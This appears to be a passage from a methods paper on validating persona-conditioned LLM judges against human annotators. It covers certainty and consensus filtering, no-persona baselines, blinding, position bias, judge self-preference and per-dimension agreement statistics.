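Other researchers can run this test cheaply before recruiting annotators. If the judge's verdicts stay the same after most of the persona is removed, annotators will probably find the removed parts unhelpful too.

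### Filtering by certainty

Dong and colleagues recommend giving priority to verdicts the judge is certain about. Filtering this way raises accuracy from 73% to 90% on PRISM and from 63% to 80% on OpinionQA, but it keeps only 12% of the PRISM items, 16% of the OpinionQA items and under 1% of the essays. A study that reports 90% agreement after filtering has validated the judge on about an eighth of the items, so it should always report the share kept.

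The items that remain are also unrepresentative. The PRISM results suggest that many are pairs where one answer is better for any user, which are the least useful for testing how well the judge assesses persona fit. In others, the profile makes the choice obvious. The filter tends to remove the difficult cases, where two competent answers suit different people and the persona gives only weak evidence of which one fits. If researchers rank models using the filtered verdicts, these cases will have little effect on the ranking.

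A certainty threshold that works for one model may be useless for another. On OpinionQA, GPT-3.5 gave a high-certainty rating to 2,890 of 2,992 answers and was no more accurate on those than on the rest. Command R+ gave that rating to only two answers. Researchers who want to filter by certainty should choose the threshold on a separate set of items with human labels, then report agreement both with and without the filter. Annotators should also label the uncertain items. If they agree with one another on items the judge rated as uncertain, the persona contains information that the judge did not use.

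### Comparing with a no-persona judge

Suppose that in 80 of 100 pairs one response is better for every persona, and in the other 20 the better response depends on the persona. Annotators always choose the better one. A judge that ignores the persona is right on 95% of the first group (76 pairs) and, by chance, on half of the second (10 pairs), so it agrees with the annotators on 86% of all pairs.

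Now suppose a persona-conditioned judge reaches 90%. If it gets 76 of the first 80 right, it gets 14 of the other 20 right, or 70%. That is better than guessing but well below 90%. No claim about persona fit should rest on an agreement figure without a no-persona judge as the baseline.

Comparing results with and without personas is only fair if nothing else in the prompt changes. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) describes a simulation in which people with different personas decided whether to accept revised versions of an engagement letter. With personas, one revision's acceptance rate was 17.25 percentage points higher than the other's. Without them, it was 15.50 points lower. But the researchers had also assembled the two prompts differently, so they could not say how much of the reversal came from removing the personas.

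A mismatched persona is a useful third condition because it keeps the length and format of the prompt the same. *PERSONAJUDGE* made a similar comparison using examples of past verdicts. With examples from the right annotator, the models matched 47.7% of harmlessness verdicts and 51.5% of helpfulness verdicts, averaged over all the settings tested. With examples from other annotators, they matched 45.0% and 47.1%. The gains of 2.7 and 4.4 points are small, but they can be credited to information about the individual and not just to having examples in the prompt.

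Without such a control, a gain is easy to misread. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* tested six LLMs as judges of search results, using two collections of queries and eight persona conditions. It found no consistent benefit from personas, with average agreement with human labels rising in only 26 of the 96 comparisons.

The largest gain in κ (weighted so that near misses count less) was 0.039, for Qwen-2.5-72B. It came from personas that the researchers had chosen to be unrelated to the query, such as a list of skills in purchasing and supply management for a question about school testing. A relevant point of view therefore cannot explain the improvement. The human assessors had not seen these personas, so there was no strong reason to expect closer agreement.

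### Showing the same pair under two personas

A second control keeps the two responses fixed and changes the persona. If people prefer response B for the beginner and response A for the developer, the judge's choice should switch too, but it should stay the same if people prefer one response for both. This tests the use of the persona more directly than overall agreement does, because a judge that chooses by length alone will give the same verdict for both personas.

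In an invented example, the annotators and the judge each label 100 pairs, once for the beginner and once for the developer. Whenever both change their label between the two personas, they change it in the same direction.

| | Judge switches | Judge doesn't switch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators switch | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Annotators don't switch | 4 | 76 | 80 |

The judge and the annotators agree on whether to switch in 90 pairs. But a judge that never switched would agree in 80, so the rows should be reported separately. This judge switched in 70% of the pairs where people did, and in 5% of the others.

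Both rows matter because a model can ignore a persona or apply it where it is irrelevant. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) tests simulated users described as willing or unwilling to take risks on a business decision where risk matters and on a choice between two colours. A model that gives the same colour answer for both personas might be applying the risk description correctly or ignoring the persona, and only the business decision can show which. The opposite failure is spillover, where the risk description changes the choice of colour. A coding judge would show spillover if it started preferring different variable names for beginners when annotators saw no reason to.

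*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to over 20,000 synthetic examples. Each description of what the user wants has a counterpart that reverses the preference between the same two responses, so a judge that ignores the description can't do better than chance. GPT-4 Turbo generated the examples so that the right choice is fairly easy once the description is known. A high score therefore shows that a judge uses the description, but is only weak evidence that it can handle a subtle one.

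A change in the judge's verdict is not by itself evidence of good judgement. *EMPA* (2026), which evaluates emotional support from chatbots, kept 251 replies unchanged and reversed some of the user's priorities. The judge's score fell in 72.5% of cases. The average fall was 1.22 points, from an average of 2.61, but the median was 0.17, so a minority of large drops accounts for much of the average fall. The replies had all been selected because they scored above zero for the original persona, so some would score lower a second time by chance, even if nothing changed. Scoring them again with the original persona would show how many.

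Human labels vary in the same way, so a study needs several annotators per persona, with some pairs labeled by more than one of them. Otherwise, ordinary disagreement will look like switching. It is also better to use different annotators for the two personas, because someone who sees the same pair twice will guess what the study is about and may exaggerate the contrast.

### How many personas, and what to report

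The right number of personas depends on the claim. A company with three kinds of customer can validate three personas thoroughly and doesn't need a fourth. If the claim is that a judge works for personas in general, the personas are themselves a sample, and thirty personas with ten pairs each would be more informative than two with 150 each. But ten pairs give very little evidence about any one persona. Anyone deciding to replace annotators for a particular persona needs enough labels to test the judge on that persona alone.

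Personas that are opposites give a judge the easiest test. The human study by Itzhak and colleagues used only the beginner and the developer, and a judge might do well on both by simply choosing the longer answer for the beginner and the shorter one for the developer. The two personas left out were probably harder, since LLM judges agreed with one another least about one of them, the AI Researcher (κ = 0.28, against 0.45 for the Advanced Developer). A good set therefore includes some personas that differ in only one respect, such as two beginners, one of them in a hurry. At least one persona should also break the stereotype, like the YouTube profile that combines expertise with a liking for tutorials.

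Studies should publish the full text of every persona, because small changes in wording can affect the verdicts. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) found that an LLM judge mostly repeated its decided preferences when it saw the same pairs again about thirteen hours later. But when the researchers paraphrased the persona descriptions, one of six preference reversals did not hold. A judge can therefore give consistent verdicts on repeated pairs and still depend on a particular phrase. Running it on two or three paraphrases of each persona takes little extra work and would show how often that happens.

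Researchers should publish everything the judge and the annotators each received, since the two can differ. Itzhak and colleagues gave their annotators a plain-language description, while the judge received a profile that also included importance weights and style instructions. For personas derived from data, researchers should also report the source material, the prompt that produced the profile and any changes they made by hand.

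## Selecting the response pairs and hiding which model wrote them

An LLM judge can label thousands of items cheaply, but people can label only a small share of them. Itzhak and colleagues used 32 of their 1,196 candidate items in their human study. The measured agreement between the judge and people applies only to items like the ones people labeled, so researchers need to report how they chose those items.

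### Balancing the sample

Itzhak and colleagues spread their 32 items over eight combinations of two personas, two model pairs and two prompt types (original benchmark prompts and personalized rewrites). If every beginner item had come from one model pair and every developer item from the other, low agreement on the beginner could have been due to either the persona or the models. Balance also keeps one lopsided comparison from dominating the sample. On original prompts, the LLM judges preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 for the beginner about nine times in ten. If annotators shared that preference, a judge that always chose GPT-4o would agree with them very often on a sample made up mostly of those items.

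Splitting 32 items across eight combinations leaves few in each. Only eight of the items had personalized prompts (or ten, judging by the paper's agreement counts), which leaves two or three for each persona and model pair. With two items, one disagreement cuts agreement from 100% to 50%. A balanced sample of this size can support an overall agreement rate, but not a separate rate for each combination. It also gives every combination equal weight, so if the full evaluation has far more items of one kind, the overall rate has to be reweighted to match.

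Two of the 32 items were calibration items, which all six annotators labelled. The other 30 went to two annotators each. Calibration items show whether annotators understand the task in the same way, but they can have too much influence on the results. Six people form 15 pairs, so these two items produced half of the 60 human–human comparisons. It would be better to report agreement on calibration items separately.

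Missing responses can also distort a sample. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) excludes a model's missing response from the evaluation of that prompt, and acknowledges that this may cause selection bias. A validation study can also leave out pairs with a missing response, since annotators have nothing to compare, but it should report how many responses were missing for each model.

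### Long responses and tired annotators

Each annotator in the study by Itzhak and colleagues compared 12 pairs in about an hour, choosing a winner or tie on seven quality dimensions and then overall. That is 96 verdicts, or one about every 38 seconds, including the time to read the code. Personalized prompts made the work harder because both the prompts and the responses were longer. Two annotators agreed on the overall winner 94% of the time on original prompts and 40% on personalized ones. Itzhak and colleagues call the personalized results inconclusive, which is fair for so few items.

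Overly long responses had already been removed from the pool. This makes the annotators' work more bearable, but it excludes many of the responses that a personalized system would produce. Shortening them instead is worse, because length is part of what suits or annoys a user.

A better solution is to give each person less to do. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) showed each of their 556 participants only five of the study's 30 pairs of literary passages. A persona study could do the same with long responses, or ask only for an overall preference on the longest pairs. Reporting agreement separately for short and long pairs would show whether length is a problem.

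### How a consensus filter raises agreement

A consensus filter keeps an item for the human study only if several LLM judges agree on it. Itzhak and colleagues required at least two of their three judges to agree on the overall winner, and removed items that all the judges called a tie. Together with the length limit, these rules cut the pool from 1,196 items to 667.

Like filtering by certainty, such a filter mostly removes hard items, where a judge is most likely to differ from people. There is a reasonable argument for it when people can label only 32 items, since labeling pairs with no clear winner seems wasteful.

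Suppose a pool has 600 easy items and 400 hard ones. The judge agrees with annotators on 90% of the easy items and 55% of the hard ones. The filter keeps 95% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones.

| | Whole pool | Kept by the filter | Removed by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 600 | 570 | 30 |
| Hard items | 400 | 160 | 240 |
| Human–judge agreement | 76% | 82% | 59% |

Agreement rises from 76% to 82%, and about a quarter of the disagreements disappear, although the judge hasn't changed. The real effect could be larger, because the example assumes the hard items that pass the filter are as hard as the ones that don't.

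The LLM judges used by Itzhak and colleagues show a similar rise in agreement. They agreed with one another 78% of the time across the main evaluation and 79% on its original prompts, but 90.9% on the original-prompt items in the human study. The last figure corresponds to unanimous verdicts on 19 of 22 items and two-to-one splits on the other three, so the human annotators saw very few original-prompt items that divided the judges.

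The filter accounts for only part of the rise, because choosing model pairs that are easy to tell apart has much the same effect. The human study left out the match-up between Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B, on which the judges had agreed only 64% of the time, and kept two on which they had agreed 85% and 82% of the time.

The selection is also somewhat circular, because the three judges that selected the items were the same three that Itzhak and colleagues then compared with people. When one judge makes an unusual mistake, it tends to disagree with the other two, and the item is less likely to pass the filter. The filter can therefore exclude the errors the study is meant to find.

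A filtered sample is still useful for finding serious failures. If people often disagree with the judges where the judges agree with one another, something is wrong with the judges, the annotators or the task. On the personalized items in the human study, the LLM judges agreed with one another every time, but people agreed with them only half the time. High agreement between people and judges on filtered items is less informative, because it is weak evidence about the items left out.

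The simplest remedy is to draw items at random from the whole pool. In the example, a random sample of 30 would contain about 12 hard items, enough to affect the result.

If hard items are rare, researchers can sample by difficulty and reweight the results. In the example, they might label 100 items that pass the filter and 100 that fail it, and find agreement of about 82% and 59%. A plain average would be 71%, which is too low because failed items make up half the sample but only 27% of the pool. Weighting the two figures by 73% and 27% gives the correct figure for the pool, 76%.

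The two figures are also worth reporting separately, since anyone using the judge will want to know how well it does when other judges disagree with it. Nobody can calculate this for the study by Itzhak and colleagues, because the annotators saw only items that passed the filter.

### What to hide, and from whom

Blinding means hiding which model or experimental condition produced each response. The usual method is to label the responses A and B, as Itzhak and colleagues did. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* also stores the list of which model wrote each response separately, where it is inaccessible during judging.

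Hiding the experimental condition matters when one response comes from a personalized system and the other from a generic one, because an annotator who knows which is which may look for signs of personalization and reward them. When both responses answer the same personalized prompt, seeing that the prompt is personalized gives annotators no reason to favour either response.

Annotators also shouldn't see the judge's verdict. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes a "rubber-stamp effect", citing experiments in which people who saw an LLM's answer first were much more likely to agree with it, even when it was plainly wrong. The effect grows as annotators get tired. A study that asks people to check the judge's verdicts will overstate agreement. Annotators shouldn't see each other's labels either, or they will copy one another and inflate human–human agreement.

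The LLM judge also shouldn't know which model wrote each response, but model names can end up in its input by accident. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked three LLMs to score four documents out of 10 for writing quality, changing only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Claude" to "Document_from_Gemini". Each judge scored each version 152 times. The average effects were small, mostly 0.1 to 0.2 points, but with Claude Sonnet 5.5 the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring filenames for one document reached 0.85 points.

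The effect also changed direction between documents. Compared with rival labels, a Claude label lowered Sonnet's score for a book extract by 0.56 points and raised its score for an exam answer by 0.75. Subtracting an average bias from every score would therefore not solve the problem. A persona study that stores responses under names like "gpt51_beginner_personalized" should check that these names never appear in the judge's prompt.

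### Experiments with false labels

The experiment by Haverals and Martin is the closest to a persona study, because people chose between two texts. Each pair told the same short story in a particular style, with one version by the French writer Raymond Queneau (in translation) and the other by GPT-4. Participants chose the version that better matched the style. They chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without author labels, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% with the labels swapped.

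The labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and 13 LLM judges' choices by 34.3 points. Queneau's fame might explain some of the effect on people, but it doesn't explain the effect on LLMs, which was about as large when the labels were just "AI-authored" and "Human-authored".

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether authorship labels affect LLMs. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 40 people to rate their trust in answers to health questions on a five-point scale. Answers labelled as human-written averaged 3.80 and those labelled as AI-generated averaged 3.67, regardless of who wrote them. All eight LLM judges also gave higher ratings to answers labelled as human-written, although not every difference was statistically significant.

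In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found that authorship labels had a much larger effect on people and no reliable effect on LLMs. Their 505 participants rated the logic of news comments on a five-point scale. Comments with faulty reasoning averaged 3.35 when labelled as human-written, 2.53 when labelled as AI-written and 2.40 with no label. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, no two labels produced significantly different ratings.

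The type of judgement may explain some of this difference. Whether an argument is faulty has a more definite answer than whether a passage captures a style, so a label is less able to influence an LLM that can follow the argument. Persona fit is more like style, so the large effects that Haverals and Martin found are probably the better guide to how labels would affect it.

Real model names can matter as well. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write posts on ten topics, then choose the best post on each topic. Claude chose its own posts 60% of the time when they were labelled correctly, and 18% when they were labelled as Gemini's. Ten topics are too few for precise figures, but the drop is large. Scores for qualities such as coherence moved by at most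 12 percentage points, but even a small change in score can reverse the winner when two responses are close.

Showing model names can raise or lower agreement between the human annotators and the LLM judge. If both have the same bias about a model, they will agree more often for a reason unrelated to persona fit. If the names affect only one of them, they will agree less often.

The judge's explanations are unlikely to reveal bias based on a text's stated source. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that LLM judges favoured texts attributed to experts most, then those attributed to other people, then those attributed to LLMs, but almost never mentioned the source in their explanations.

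### What blinding cannot hide

Even with the model names removed, an annotator could learn after a few pairs to tell GPT-5.1's short answers from GPT-OSS-20B's tutorials. Popov notes that favourite words and cadence are harder to remove than metadata.

Personalized responses can be recognizable too. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same tasks with and without a role such as cardiologist. In the four Qwen models, the role raised scores for expert depth by 18 to 20 percentage points, and the gains remained after the researchers controlled for length. The change was close to zero in Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers assigned the role to the model and did not describe a user, but the effects of tailoring an answer to a user may well be just as visible.

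The wording of some responses reveals that they were personalized, as when one begins "Since you're taking a statistics course." This matters especially because LLM judges may reward the mention of a user's attributes even when the answer is no more useful. Deleting the phrase would improve the blinding, but it would also change what the user reads, and some users may like the phrase. Researchers could keep the original response in the main study and test an edited copy on a separate group of annotators. If annotators no longer prefer the response once the phrase is removed, the rest of it was not better suited to the user.

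Rewriting every response in a uniform style also goes too far, because tone and structure are part of what people judge in a persona study. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends removing stylistic markers and model-specific formatting where possible, which makes sense if the aim is to compare correctness. For persona fit, it is safer to remove only what a user would never see, such as metadata, and leftovers like "Here is the rewritten version:", which Haverals and Martin deleted from GPT-4's passages.

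### Response order

People can have position bias too. An annotator who can't decide, or has stopped reading, may pick the response on the left out of habit. If one model's responses are always on the left, it gets extra wins. For example, if an annotator picks the left response without reading on 20% of items, and the two models are otherwise evenly matched, the model on the left would win 60% of comparisons.

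Randomizing the order spreads those extra wins across both models, but it doesn't recover the lost judgements, because half of the careless choices will still be wrong when one response is clearly better. Itzhak and colleagues randomized the order for half of the assignments. If the other half kept a fixed order, one model came first in about three-quarters of all assignments. It is better to put each model first exactly half the time within each persona and model pair.

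When two people label the same item, they should see the two responses in opposite orders. If they see the same order, a shared habit of picking the left response makes them agree more often. With opposite orders, that habit lowers their agreement, so it is easier to notice. Researchers can also count how often each annotator picks the left response, which should be close to half of the non-tied choices if the orders are balanced.

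An LLM judge can compare every pair in both orders, but human annotators would remember the responses, so they judge each pair only once. The judge's final label therefore combines two readings, which is a reason to expect somewhat more noise in the human labels.

### When a judge is also a contestant

Self-preference, an LLM judge's tendency to favour its own responses, is hard to measure because the responses it favours may actually be better. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoided this problem by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers with the models' names hidden. If a model ranks its own answer second and the other seven judges rank it fourth on average, its self-preference on that question is two places.

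All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. Revealing the models' names reduced this self-preference by only 0.09 places, so hiding the names is not enough to stop it.

This may be because a model writes the kind of answer it would also rate highly. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested judges on material with no writing style. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7. Most gave their own selections higher scores on average. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. The remaining advantage was only 0.003 points.

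The judges scored the same selection 0.43 points higher when the prompt labelled it "your own selection" than when the prompt attributed it to another language model, regardless of who had made it. Names had only a small effect in the study by Ansari and colleagues, perhaps because a judge doesn't recognize its own model name as referring to itself.

Self-preference varies between models. In a second experiment with 90 unlabelled LLM-written texts, Popov found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon scored texts from their own model families 0.34 and 0.55 points higher than expected, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its family's texts 0.28 points lower than expected.

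In the study by Itzhak and colleagues, some of the judges were also models being compared. GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B all judged the comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B. As a check, the researchers recalculated the results using only disjoint judges, which are models not included in the comparison. The table shows GPT-5.1's win rate against GPT-OSS-20B on personalized prompts.

| Persona | All three judges | Disjoint judge only |
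|---|---|---|
| Beginner Student | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Intermediate Learner | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| AI Researcher | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Advanced Developer | 0.58 | 0.40 |

The preferred model changed for the Advanced Developer, and the win rate fell by about 20 points for two of the four personas. Itzhak and colleagues describe the results as mostly similar, which is true of their other match-ups but too generous for this one.

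The fall in GPT-5.1's win rate doesn't measure self-preference alone, because both contestants were removed as judges and any preference GPT-OSS-20B had for its own answers would have lowered that rate. Only Qwen3-14B was left, so the new figures may partly reflect that judge's biases. If the three judges counted equally, the two contestants must have given GPT-5.1 a combined win rate of about 0.67 for the developer persona. Itzhak and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 was more favourable to itself for this persona, so self-preference is a plausible part of the explanation.

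Several disjoint judges from different companies would give a clearer answer. Excluding judges closely related to the models being compared would also help. In the comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B counted as disjoint, although OpenAI made all three.

With human labels, researchers can test for self-preference more directly by taking the items where the judge and the annotators chose different winners and counting how often the judge sided with its own model. If it did so in 16 of 20 cases, self-preference would be a likely cause, though that model's style might also appeal to LLM judges in general. Having a disjoint judge rate the same items would help to distinguish between these explanations. Itzhak and colleagues can't run this test on the match-up where the judges mattered most, because their human study did not include it.

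### Preparing items and testing the blinding

A workable procedure for preparing each item is:

1. Draw the item at random within its combination of persona, prompt type and model pair, and record its chance of selection.
2. Save both responses unchanged, then make display copies without model names, metadata or leftover text that a user wouldn't see. Display both copies in the same font and layout, but keep the formatting each model chose.
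3. Search the copies for phrases that reveal the model or the condition, such as "as you mentioned in your profile", and record any that remain.
4. Give the responses neutral labels and random file names. Store the key where neither the annotators nor the people checking their work can see it.
5. Assign opposite orders to the two annotators, and run the judge in both orders.
6. Collect every label before anyone sees the judge's verdicts, and decide which annotators to exclude before opening the key.

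Researchers can then test whether the blinding worked. After the main task, they show annotators some new pairs and two example responses from each model, and ask which model wrote which response. If one system was personalized, annotators guess which response came from it. Random guesses would be right half the time, so about 40 to 60 correct out of 100 independent guesses is compatible with chance. New pairs are better than ones the annotators have already judged, because people may assume that the response they liked came from the model they admire.

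A high score shows that people can recognize the models, but not that this affected their preferences. Swapping the labels, as Haverals and Martin did, would test that. A separate group of annotators sees some of the pairs with the correct model names, and another group sees the same pairs with the names exchanged. Nahar and colleagues also asked participants at the end which label they had seen, a useful check that they had noticed it. If preferences hardly change when the names are exchanged, recognizing a model's style probably did little harm. If they change a lot and annotators are also good at guessing, hiding the names did not blind the annotators.

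## Rating quality dimensions separately

For each pair of responses, Itzhak and colleagues asked which served the persona better overall and which won or tied on each of seven quality dimensions, because an overall preference doesn't include the reasons for it. On the original prompts, for example, their LLM judges often favoured GPT-OSS-20B over GPT-5.1 on clarity and tone, but GPT-5.1 on cognitive load. An overall win rate doesn't show this difference, which someone choosing a model for easily overwhelmed students would want to know about.

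Verdicts on separate dimensions can also expose a judge that picks the right response for the wrong reason. For instance, a judge that favours length may disagree with annotators about cognitive load. But this only works if people understand each dimension the same way.

### The seven dimensions and where they overlap

Itzhak and colleagues based their dimensions on a survey of 51 AI users and on 40 public comparisons of models, such as YouTube reviews and Reddit threads. For single-turn coding questions, they replaced two broad dimensions with narrower ones, context awareness and persona consistency.

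| Quality dimension | What it covers | Main overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | How readable and well organized the response is for this user | Cognitive load, since poor ordering harms both |
| Tone/style fit | Whether the tone and style match what the user expects | Anthropomorphism, since a "robotic" reply can lose on both |
| Workflow fit | Whether the user can put the response to use with little friction | Context awareness, since code that ignores a constraint is hard to use |
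| Cognitive load | How mentally taxing the response is | Clarity |
| Context awareness | Whether the response respects the task's context and constraints | Workflow fit |
| Persona consistency | Whether the response fits the intended user's role | Overall preference |
| Anthropomorphism | Whether the interaction feels human or robotic | Tone/style fit |

Persona consistency is the hardest dimension to separate from the others. A response that fits the user's role is more or less one that serves the persona better, so annotators may just repeat their overall preference when they rate it.

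Two of the definitions also leave unclear whether the reply with more or less of the quality should win. "A wins on cognitive load" presumably means that A is less taxing, but a hurried annotator could read it the other way. For anthropomorphism, one annotator might choose the reply that sounds more human, while another might choose the drier one because the Advanced Developer would prefer it.

### Writing a definition that two people apply alike

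A usable definition covers one question, states which direction is better and describes what each answer means. *Play Favorites* (2025) nearly does this for completeness, which it defines as whether an output contains the necessary information and detail. Its second-lowest option is "less than half" of what is necessary. Annotators can still disagree about what is necessary, but they use the same scale.

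The conciseness question in the same rubric is clear, but its name is misleading. Annotators rate how focused the output is on the input. A long answer that stays on topic would score well, so annotators could agree perfectly even though their ratings don't measure brevity.

Definitions of quality dimensions need testing before the main study. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) wrote seven yes-or-no criteria for chatbot replies to users with psychosis. They tried the criteria on three sample cases and rewrote the definitions on which raters agreed poorly. Two people then rated 64 replies to new cases and reached a κ of 0.80.

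The LLM judges still agreed with the human annotators much less on some criteria than on others. The majority vote of three judges had a κ of 0.97 with the human consensus on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it embellished the user's delusion. Reese and colleagues suggest that embellishment is too abstract. The wording may also be part of the problem, since a single answer has to cover whether the reply encourages, gives advice in line with, embellishes or expands on the delusion.

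For the Beginner Student, a definition of clarity might read: "Which response could this student follow with less outside help? Count unexplained terms and skipped steps. Ignore friendliness and length. Choose a tie if you expect the student to get stuck equally often with either response." One or two borderline examples would also help.

The judge should get the same definition as the annotators. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed instructions made judges' scores more consistent across versions of a prompt. Consistency doesn't guarantee agreement with people, but without it a small change in wording could alter the result.

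### Agreement on each dimension

For the original prompts, Itzhak and colleagues report the highest agreement on tone/style fit, at 92.3% (κ = 0.81), and the lowest on anthropomorphism, at 38.8% (κ = 0.05). Agreement across all dimension verdicts was 56.9%, or 79.4% excluding items that either rater called a tie.

These figures average over every pair of raters, including pairs of LLM judges and pairs of people. The next table separates human–human from human–judge agreement. (The human–human figure for anthropomorphism is calculated from the other averages.)

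| Quality dimension | Human–human | Human–judge | Human–judge κ | Human–judge, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone/style fit | 97.8% | 88.0% | 0.75 | 95.2% |
| Persona consistency | 67.0% | 63.5% | 0.46 | 92.2% |
| Clarity | 48.7% | 56.6% | 0.30 | 70.3% |
| Cognitive load | 42.9% | 54.7% | 0.27 | 68.4% |
| Workflow fit | 55.7% | 52.0% | 0.20 | 74.5% |
| Anthropomorphism | about 27% | 47.8% | 0.03 | 60.7% |
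| Context awareness | 42.8% | 47.6% | 0.24 | 89.5% |
| All verdicts | 54.5% | 58.6% | 0.34 | 79.2% |

Across all verdicts, the judges agreed with annotators about as often as annotators agreed with one another, but agreement among annotators was low. Judges and annotators agreed on the overall preference 89% of the time, much more often than they agreed on the individual dimensions. The consensus filter explains some of the difference, because it required the judges to agree on the overall winner but not on the dimensions.

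Ties account for more of the disagreement. On context awareness, human–judge agreement rises from 47.6% to 89.5% when ties are excluded, so the raters mostly disagreed about whether there was a difference worth mentioning and rarely picked opposite winners. On anthropomorphism, however, human–judge κ was only 0.09 even without ties.

The weighted score is awkward because it gives a lot of influence to anthropomorphism, the dimension people agreed on least, and hardly any to tone/style fit, which they agreed on most. Anthropomorphism has a weight of 5 for the Beginner Student, the same as clarity, while tone/style fit has a weight of 1 for every persona.

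On personalized prompts, the judges agreed with one another far more than people did.

| All dimension verdicts, personalized prompts | Agreement | Agreement without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Judge–judge | 68.6% | 91.7% |
| Human–human | 27.6% | 58.0% |
| Human–judge | 35.3% | 58.9% |

On clarity, the judges agreed with one another on 83.3% of verdicts, while the human annotators agreed with one another on only 20.0%. Even on tone/style fit, human–human agreement fell from 97.8% to 23.3%. Two people choosing at random among three labels would agree a third of the time, so the annotators did no better than chance.

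One confusing pair of responses could have produced most of the disagreement between annotators. All six labelled the same two calibration items, and the comparison counts imply that one of these had a personalized prompt. That item would have supplied 15 of the 24 human–human comparisons. Itzhak and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness may not fully explain the annotators' disagreement. The judges may have read long responses more carefully than people did, or they may share a bias that people lack. The judges' agreement with one another is compatible with both explanations.

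### Two other validations by dimension

Ji and colleagues tested how a model's responses change when it answers in a role such as cardiologist, and they checked their LLM judge against three human annotators on eight dimensions. The annotators scored 100 pairs of responses without knowing which response in each pair was written with the role. For each dimension, an LLM had written three to seven yes-or-no questions about the task. The annotators and the judge answered the same questions, for a total of 2,443 answers per rater.

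Human–human κ was 0.619, and the judge's κ with the three annotators was 0.693, 0.596 and 0.700. On average, the judge therefore applied the checklists about as consistently as another person would, but agreement varied widely between dimensions.

| Dimension | Judge's κ with the three annotators |
|---|---|
| Fidelity to the assigned persona | 0.77–0.83 |
| Depth of expert content | 0.76–0.78 |
| Procedural completeness | 0.73–0.78 |
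| Domain correctness | 0.69–0.80 |
| No unsupported specifics | 0.49–0.63 |
| Task consistency across turns | 0.43–0.57 |
| Register and genre | 0.36–0.54 |
| Style consistency across turns | 0.06–0.51 |

Ji and colleagues limit their claims to fit these results. They use exact figures for expert depth and procedural completeness, rely only on the direction of the results for unsupported specifics and task consistency, and treat register and style consistency as purely descriptive. Other studies should do the same rather than quote the average κ and trust every dimension equally.

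They attribute the low agreement on register and style consistency to how subjective these qualities are. That is plausible, but hard to reconcile with the near-perfect agreement on tone in the coding study. Lopsided labels may also have contributed, since κ tends to be low when almost everything passes, and seven of the eight models averaged close to or above 90 out of 100 on register across the full benchmark. Choosing which of two very different responses has the better tone is also easier than deciding whether one response's tone is acceptable.

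High agreement with people didn't make every result robust. On domain correctness, the main judge's scores were 0.08 points higher with the role on a five-point scale. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the same 200 pairs, their scores were 0.07 and 0.15 points lower with the role. With effects this small, a judge can match people on most checklist questions and still get the direction of the comparison wrong. Agreement on the shared checklists also doesn't show that they contained the right questions.

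*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a weaker validation. Six annotators checked the judge on 34 records for each of three dimensions.

| Dimension | Lowest annotator | Highest annotator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant personalization (mentioning user details the question doesn't need) | 82.4% | 97.1% | 89.7% |
| Sycophantic bias (leaning towards the user's opinion) | 76.5% | 91.2% | 84.8% |
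| Preference narrowing (leaving out options useful to the user) | 70.6% | 97.1% | 84.4% |

For irrelevant personalization and sycophantic bias, the annotators saw the judge's score and rationale and said whether these were sound. For preference narrowing, they checked options that an LLM had already marked as useful. The rubber-stamp effect probably made these percentages higher than blind labelling would have. Wang and colleagues overstate the result when they say the percentages demonstrate that the automated evaluation is reliable.

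The spread between annotators is more informative. On preference narrowing, one annotator approved 33 of the 34 records and another only 24, so they disagreed on at least nine. The stricter of the two was the most lenient of all six on irrelevant personalization. Annotators evidently differed in how they understood each dimension, not just in how strict they were in general, and the averages alone would not show this.

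### The halo effect

The halo effect is the tendency for an overall impression to influence every separate rating. An annotator who likes a response's friendly opening may also rate it clearer, easier to use and better suited to the student, without really checking those qualities. Seven verdicts then contain little more information than one. Agreement can still look excellent, because two raters with the same overall impression will match on every dimension.

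One way to look for a halo effect is to code each verdict as 1 if A wins, 0 for a tie and −1 if B wins, then correlate each rater's verdicts on one dimension with their verdicts on another across all items. High correlations suggest a halo effect but don't prove one, because a well-organized response is likely to be both clearer and less tiring to read.

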